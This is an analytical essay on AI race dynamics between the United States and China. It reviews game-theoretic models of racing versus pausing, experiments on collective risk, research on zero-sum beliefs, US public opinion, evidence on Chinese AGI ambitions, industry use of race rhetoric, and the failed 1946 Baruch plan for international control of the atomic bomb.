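In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each country either races to build superintelligence or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. The pause is temporary, and one of the countries still ends up with superintelligence, but safely. The 15 per cent is based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Such surveys do not measure how much of the danger comes from racing.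 The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

A simplified version of their model shows how the argument works. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each country. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A country that races always beats one that pauses, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives country A's expected payoff when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

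| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| A pauses, B races | −0.15 | −0.75 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1. Raising *C* to 5 makes it a trust dilemma, because A then does better to pause if B pauses.

If B pauses, A can turn even odds into certain victory by racing, a gain worth *W*/2. But racing also brings a 15 per cent chance of turning that win into a catastrophe, a loss of 1 + *C*. One game turns into the other when 0.15 × (1 + *C*) is greater than *W*/2, because mutual pausing is then stable. If *W* is 1, *C* must exceed about 2.33. If *W* is 0.5, because the loser keeps half the value of a win, *C* must exceed only about 0.67. A smaller danger is therefore enough to make restraint stable when the winner can keep less for itself.

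In both cases, however large *C* becomes, each country does better to race if the other is racing, because pausing alone lets the other win and leaves the risk at 15 per cent. When *C* is 5, both countries expect to lose by racing, but each expects to lose more by pausing alone. They can therefore stay in a race that neither wants, as the firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

A larger catastrophe reduces how much trust is necessary. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 5, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 52 per cent likely to pause. Raising *C* to 10 lowers that threshold to 27 per cent. Keeping *C* at 5 but halving *W* to 0.5 lowers it to 25 per cent.

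*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI, and the other gets a smaller benefit from adopting it later. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived cost of going faster, both countries are likely to go faster, and they can get stuck in a race that neither can leave on its own, although both would gain by leaving it together. If the perceived cost exceeds the advantage, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that risks which accumulate as AI develops could create conditions for cooperation.

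### Four strategic worlds

In the full model, Roussel and colleagues let a country that pauses win some of the time, even against one that races. Its chances depend on the capability gap and on σ. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's position, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead would still be 0.05 ahead if it paused while the laggard raced. They name four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The ranges of *C* in the table come from their formulas, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

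| World | Stable outcome | Level rivals | Leader 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

If *C* is high enough, a country pauses even when its rival races, so trust is unnecessary. Pausing still leaves it some chance of winning safely, and a severe enough catastrophe makes that chance worth more than better odds in a dangerous race. A lower *W* and a higher σ both make restraint easier. For level rivals, reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two boundaries from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing is then a less reliable way to win.

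The results for unequal rivals conflict with Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy, in which a runner close to the finish had good reason to run because there was no other way to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can pause and still expect to win, so it has little reason to take risks, and the laggard becomes the obstacle to restraint. Which account fits the United States and China depends on whether the United States would still be ahead after pausing. A lead of a few months might not survive a long pause.

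Governments act on their estimate of *C*, which Roussel and colleagues think is rising. They point to the 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, to opinion polls, and to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded soon afterwards. But a government can fund safety research and still keep racing, as America's AI Action Plan shows.

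### Rivals who can respond to each other

In the models by Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al., each side chooses only once. Real competitors can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a development speed from zero to one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk never falls, and may grow, as that firm's capability moves further above the threshold.

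A firm can race at full speed, or it can pace itself by staying level with the threshold. Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Which behaviour is stable depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. The table uses their formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. The rates are per unit of the model's time, which does not correspond to any calendar period.

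| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α, here 1 | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the extra growth that both firms get if they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms do better when both race, so they have no reason to cooperate on pacing. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is greater than this, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, both firms prefer that both pace, but each will race if the other does, which makes this another trust dilemma.

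Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. One firm is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If it waits for the rival to catch up and the two then pace together, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

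Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But firms also have to start pacing early enough. If capability is already far above the threshold, existing systems will stay dangerous until safety catches up, even if firms stop. By stopping, the leader would give up growth and still face the risk, so it prefers to race.

Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's systems only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot undo. If *g* is 0.5, a year of secret racing gains half a year of full-speed progress. When the danger is low, pacing fails even with a short delay, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and the longest tolerable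 delay shrinks as the danger falls. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, that limit is about 0.6 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, it falls to about 0.09.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the competitors can use the knowledge in different ways. A team that chooses its safety level once can only use knowledge of its rivals to judge how many precautions it must drop to win. A firm that can change its speed later can threaten to race if its rival does, and the threat works only if the firm can see what its rival is doing. Transparency between governments should therefore help most when they already have an agreement to enforce. Without one, a government that learns a rival is close behind may hurry.

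Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make it more willing to slow down. It also has more to fear from a rival's progress, which the model represents as a higher β. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the upper limit stays at 1. When each side's progress mostly cancels out the other's, the two gain little by racing together, so even a small danger gives them reason to prefer a joint slowdown, though neither becomes more willing to slow down alone.

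### What people do when everyone may lose

All these models assume that players calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. Two experiments on climate change tested how people behave when a whole group will suffer unless enough of its members make sacrifices.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all of it, depending on the group, and everyone knew the risk in advance.

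| Risk of losing everything | Each member's result if all pay €20 | Each member's expected result if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

The students responded to the size of the risk roughly as the models predict. When the risk was 10 per cent, they had good reason not to pay. When it was 90 per cent, paying was clearly better for everyone as long as the others paid too. This grave and well-understood danger made cooperation possible but not reliable. Half the groups still missed the target, although on average they came close.

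In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) asked what happens when people don't know exactly where the danger begins. Each member of a ten-person group could contribute up to 20 chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each and ten €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could propose targets and make non-binding pledges beforehand.

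When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the players face a trust dilemma. If everyone contributes 15 chips, each pays €6, but if one player then holds back, everyone, including that player, loses €15. Most groups reached the threshold, even when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, so uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe did little harm to cooperation. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average group contributions fell to about 75 chips, which made catastrophe certain.

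The payoffs explain the collapse. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member. Each member also receives the usual 5 cents per chip, for a total of 20 cents. The whole group gains €2, but the contributor pays €1 and gets back only 20 cents. Uncertainty about the threshold had turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In a later experiment (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided catastrophe when the uncertain range was narrow.

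Rival AI developers face something closer to the uncertain game, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. Suppose two countries think loss of control is equally likely to occur at each of the next 100 steps in capability, and that each country would lose 20 units if it happened. The next step then adds 1 percentage point of risk, which is an expected loss of 0.2 for each country. A country that gains 0.3 from the step will take it, even though the expected loss to both countries combined is 0.4. If both knew that disaster would come at step 60, neither would take that step. Research that shows where the danger starts may therefore do more for cooperation than warnings about how terrible a loss of control would be.

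A large enough potential loss can deter rivals even when the threshold is uncertain. If each country would lose 100 from losing control, the next step carries an expected loss of 1 for each of them, and neither takes it. Similarly, in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss of more than €95 would have made each expensive chip worth buying once a group had reached 100. An uncertain threshold is therefore most harmful when governments think the catastrophe would be bad but not overwhelming.

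Governments could also agree on a limit well below the point where they think the danger begins. Crossing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so countries would have to deter each other by threatening to resume the race if they saw a violation. One agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model works this way, and both that agreement and a negotiated limit fail if violations stay hidden for too long.

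Students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to how governments would respond to a risk of extinction, and neither experiment offered a prize for getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that did include a race. In it, 172 pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

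Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if they had fallen behind or if their opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, so other researchers should repeat the test. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared danger would restrain people. It suggests that a rival's most recent move may influence a competitor more than the official estimate of the risk.

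### Two players, known payoffs, agreed risk

Most of the models have two players, which is a reasonable simplification for a contest between the United States and China, but other countries could join. Suppose five equally matched countries compete in the simplified version above, instead of two. A country that pauses with the others has only a one in five chance of winning, so it gains more by racing alone. With *W* = 1, mutual pausing is stable only if *C* exceeds 4.33, instead of 2.33. As in the stag hunt, restraint also becomes riskier when it depends on more players. An agreement between the two leaders would therefore need some way to bring in or restrain any country that could catch up while they waited.

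A pause may also not remove all of the danger, so a country's choice depends on how much more risk racing carries than pausing. If pausing still leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and racing raises it to 15, *C* must exceed 8 with two countries and *W* = 1. Gan's point that delay helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer applies here too. If two governments stopped their largest projects but did no safety research, they would give up the chance of winning for very little reduction in risk.

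The models mostly represent a country as one decision-maker with a settled view of its interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election every four years may care more about the near future than the country as a whole should. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience favours racing because the worst of the danger comes later. Companies also have their own motives, and a government that decided to pause would have to stop its companies from racing each other.

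The assumption that both sides agree on the risk is the hardest to defend. Suppose two countries agree that a catastrophe would be worth −5 to each of them and that the winner takes everything, but country A thinks racing carries a 15 per cent risk while country B thinks it is 5 per cent. By B's estimate, racing while A pauses is worth 0.70 and pausing together is worth 0.50, so B races. A would prefer a joint pause, but once it expects B to race, it does better by racing too.

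A strong suspicion that B underrates the danger is enough to give A a reason to race, because by the earlier calculation A should race if it thinks B is more than 48 per cent likely to do so. B might share A's fears and be racing only because it has the same suspicion about A. In that case an honest exchange of risk estimates could stop the race, though each country would have to consider whether the other was exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

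## Is the belief in a zero-sum race accurate, and does it help to cause the race?

A government in a trust dilemma may race only because it expects its rival to race. Its belief about the rival then matters as much as the technology, and that belief may be wrong. This mistake is easier to make for people who believe that one group's gain must be another's loss, a general outlook that psychologists and economists have studied.

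The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico, described this outlook in the 1960s as an "image of limited good". It makes sense in a village with a fixed amount of land, where one family can get more only if another gets less. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents to learn who holds it in a modern economy. They asked whether some people's gains come at others' expense in four settings: trade between countries, and relations between citizens and non-citizens, between ethnic groups, and between income classes. People who thought so in one setting tended to think so in the others, so the economists combined the answers into one index. A high score can mean that someone thinks the total is fixed or that the contest shrinks it, two beliefs that game theorists would distinguish.

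Americans whose families had moved up the income scale scored lower on zero-sum thinking, as did immigrants and their children and grandchildren. Black Americans and people with enslaved ancestors scored higher. In separate data from 72 countries, people who grew up during faster economic growth were less likely to see the world as zero-sum. High scorers in the American survey tended to favour more redistribution, more affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration, a mix that doesn't fit neatly with either party. These associations are weak evidence about whether high scorers would also favour an arms race. But Chinoy and colleagues suggest that people can keep a zero-sum outlook after the conditions that made it accurate have gone.

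Circumstances, as well as upbringing, affect how readily people think in zero-sum terms. In *The Psychology of Zero-Sum Beliefs* (2023), a review of the research, Shai Davidai and Stephanie Tepper conclude that people do so more readily when they feel threatened, when resources are or seem scarce, and when they don't deliberate. Officials in an arms race are likely to meet all three conditions. Davidai and another colleague also found that people are quicker to see others' gains as harming them than to see their own gains as harming others. An American with this bias would see the threat in a Chinese advance but overlook how threatening an American advance could look to China. Jervis described the same mistake in British thinking about the German fleet.

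### Can a message make people less cooperative?

A survey can't show whether zero-sum beliefs change what people do, because the same experiences may shape both the beliefs and the behavior. *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) tested this with an experiment on 2,116 British adults. Half recalled a time when one person could succeed only if another lost out, and the other half recalled a time when several people succeeded without hurting one another. Each group then worked through three short scenarios that reinforced the idea it had started with. Later, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to one of four international anti-poverty charities.

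The zero-sum exercise raised scores on a scale of zero-sum beliefs by a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average person to the 60th percentile of the other group. It also made people less likely to donate. Their stated support for trade, migration and redistribution between countries seemed to fall slightly, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that the belief may affect choices that cost money immediately, such as donating, more than it affects survey answers. The effect on donations disappeared when the researchers told participants how rich they were by world standards.

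The 2025 and 2026 versions of this paper report the same experiment on the same participants, so they count as one finding. In the November 2025 draft from Heidelberg University, *Zero-Sum Views Reduce Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, Balietti and Marino-Fages (2025) wrote that the exercise also modestly lowered stated support for redistribution, migration and trade. They withdrew that stronger claim in the 2026 version.

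Participants with stronger zero-sum views said they were more in favour of global redistribution, as Chinoy and colleagues found for redistribution within the United States, but strengthening those views in the experiment made people donate less. A correlation between zero-sum beliefs and support for a policy therefore does not reliably predict what would happen if a politician made the public more zero-sum. The experiment is also only weak evidence about arms races, since giving away part of a pound is a much smaller decision than slowing a national AI programme. Its most relevant result is that an exercise that never mentioned foreigners made people less generous to them.

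### How Americans weigh racing against safety

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, tested messages about an AI arms race in a survey they published in 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, every participant read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles:

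- one quoted a security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead;
- one warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk;
- one gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Americans weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

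The experiment tested how three articles affected agreement with two statements. Only one of the six possible effects was clear, which was that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the Hawking article contained the same warning and had little effect. The nationalist article also had little effect, but this does not show that race rhetoric is harmless, because even participants who read no article had read that a race was beginning. The experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to the race story and could not measure the effect of the story itself.

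The same survey found that Americans were unsure who was ahead. About 46 per cent rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research. Jeffrey Ding had estimated in 2018 that China's overall AI capability was about half that of the United States.

Newer polls seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports strong support for staying ahead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on surveys by Change Research in which voters preferred stricter rules.

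| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the United States lead the world in AI? | 72% answered 6 or more, and 37% answered 10 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter AI rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority preferred stricter rules |
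| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the lead may pass to China? | A majority preferred stricter rules |

RAND asked how much people value America's lead without mentioning a trade-off, while Change Research made them choose between the lead and something else they want. The surveys' dates and samples also differ, but that can't explain the whole disagreement. In the March 2025 survey, taken at about the same time as RAND's, most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China's progress. A person can want both the lead and regulation, and put regulation first when forced to choose. Swartz does not say how large the majorities were. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats or independents, though more of them favoured it than opposed it.

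RAND also found that respondents who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China, not from fears about AI in particular.

None of these questions involved the choice described in models of AI races, where racing raises the risk of a catastrophe and holding back lets the rival win. Stricter American rules also differ from an agreement with China, so a voter who accepts the rules might still reject a treaty, or accept one only if China had to follow it too.

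Public opinion in China matters as well, though its leaders don't face competitive elections. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel survey experiments on trade in China and the United States. They expected people in a rising power to welcome economic cooperation more than people in a declining one, because the rising power can expect growing influence over the rules, and the results supported this. If the same holds for AI, telling Americans that China is about to overtake them could make them less willing to cooperate, whether or not it is true.

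### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the belief in a zero-sum race is largely untrue. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as claiming that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, though he does not deny that the two countries compete.

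He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, set out the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project to build it. The government was promoting the use of AI across the economy, partly to reduce China's dependence on cheap exports.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* brought the evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI up to May 2026. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the country's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. Chinese companies have given away many of their best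 models, which would be strange if China wanted to keep a decisive technology to itself.

Spending plans support the same conclusion. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual figure, and they have since raised their plans.

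The best evidence on the other side is the roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented in September 2025. He called AGI a certainty and only a beginning, and described three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. DeepSeek also says it is trying to build AGI. Alibaba has a commercial reason to announce grand plans because it sells cloud computing, but American companies have commercial reasons too, and people take their similar plans seriously.

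The state has shown more interest too. In its new Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state-controlled Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the AI industry in early 2025, and the authorities have advised leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States. The government had already set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030.

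Some American writers conclude that Chinese companies and the Chinese state are running the same race. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) claims that Chinese developers closed the gap with American ones at the Communist Party's behest and with its substantial help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to tilt technological competition in favour of its own companies.

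Such help shows that China wants strong AI companies, but not that its government is trying to reach AGI first. The bank's money could just as easily pay for factory robots or chips. The Five-Year Plan's phrase is cautiously worded, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine smarter than any human. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, while policymakers and the industry as a whole focus on other contests, such as making models more efficient. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise found that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

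The evidence therefore supports a contest over markets, chips and military strength, in which a few Chinese companies also aim at AGI, rather than a state-led sprint. But China's restraint may reflect limited resources more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scaling up. If that is the reason, more chips could speed up the race, and supporters of export controls could argue that the controls contributed to China's caution. A government could also hide a project or change its mind, as Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to do once it grasped what AGI meant.

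Even proof that China was racing would not make the race zero-sum, since an accident could still ruin both countries.

### How companies used the race in Washington

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors studied how the race story spread in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them summarised the findings in Transformer. The New Yorker had earlier reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they called for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts in the same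 period.

The argument later became a standard reply to regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan. It cited the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning in the same submission about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

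Companies also used the race to support opposite policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. Nvidia went further and called the controls misguided, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's view of how to win matched its business, since AMD and Nvidia sell chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

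It is harder to establish how much this persuaded anyone. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries. After witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values, several senators made the same connection. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he mentions China. Both accounts suggest influence, but the senators may already have agreed with the witnesses, and Andreessen is describing his own success.

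SB 1047 is a mixed case. California's legislature passed the bill despite the campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Not everyone who believed in the race stood to profit from it. Transformer also traces the Biden administration's policy to researchers who worried about catastrophic risks, some of them at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with such risks that is also Transformer's main funder. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Hawks make a similar accusation about their opponents. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* alleges that China covertly stirs up American opposition to data centres. Even if it does, the opponents' arguments,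 like the companies', still have to be judged on their merits.

### From belief to policy to response

Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is that talk of a race could cause one. Whether this can happen depends on the structure of the game. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, where the winner takes everything and a catastrophe has a payoff of −5, each country should pause if it thinks the other is at least 52 per cent likely to pause. Suppose country B is 80 per cent likely to pause, but country A has heard so much about a race that it puts the chance at 40 per cent. The table shows A's expected payoff.

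| | By A's mistaken estimate (40%) | By the true chance (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A races | −0.155 | 0.015 |

A races because of its mistaken belief. Once B sees this, B does better by racing too. This makes A's false belief true, and A will probably think it was right from the start. If the catastrophe were worth only −1, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and correcting the belief would change nothing.

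For the United States and China, such a loop would have to run from American beliefs to American policy, then to a Chinese response, and back to American beliefs. The first step has good support. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022 general worry about the misuse of AI turned into worry that China would reach AGI first, and that this led to the chip controls of October 2022. Axios reporters later recalled that Biden's senior officials privately presented every move as a way to keep China from winning in AI. But the government also justified the controls by China's military use of advanced chips, which would have worried it even without any prospect of AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has since loosened the controls repeatedly, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing.

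There is also good evidence that China responded. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls made computing power more expensive and harder to get, and Chinese developers turned to more efficient models and to chips that the rules still allowed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that the Chinese government summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected hidden functions in its chips, which the company denied. UTS expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency. When the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of economists whether the American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry within ten years, 63 per cent agreed, 33 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed, weighted by their confidence. On a separate question, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said her research had convinced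 her that past controls had slowed China down.

DeepSeek shows how such a response can strengthen the original belief. It trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. When R1 appeared in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order on AI safety.

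Nobody has shown that American pressure is pushing China's government towards a race for AGI. So far China has responded by making its own chips and using fewer of them, which any country might do after losing a supplier. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, perhaps even around Taiwan, but this is a forecast. The most direct testimony is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

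Some of the timing fits poorly with the theory that belief in a race helps to cause it. DeepSeek was pursuing AGI in 2023, before Congress's commission called for a Manhattan Project, and OpenAI's example may have inspired it more than anything American officials said. The National Institute for Public Policy instead attributes the contest to the United States and China wanting different world orders. On that view, they would compete just as hard without any talk of a race. Chinese records could help to decide between these explanations. If they showed that officials who wanted an AGI programme won their argument by pointing to American plans, they would provide the evidence missing from Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, but governments rarely publish such discussions while they still matter.

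## Have rivals governed dangerous technologies together before?

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he points out that states with very different world views have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. But governments also knew about the danger when a plan for international control of the atomic bomb collapsed within a year, and when one of the main sponsors of a ban on biological weapons secretly broke it.

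### The offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States offered to give up its own. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new United Nations commission and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch had adapted a proposal that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department. They did not believe inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage.

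Baruch's version left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe this first step as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was, then abandon the plan and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

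Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 bombs between them.

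Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it would have happened even without some of its causes. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and most expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Baruch made matters worse by fixating on the veto, which would have meant little once a violation had wrecked the arrangement. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that even a better negotiator would have succeeded without very different circumstances, such as military parity or less conflict over Europe. They also warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case.

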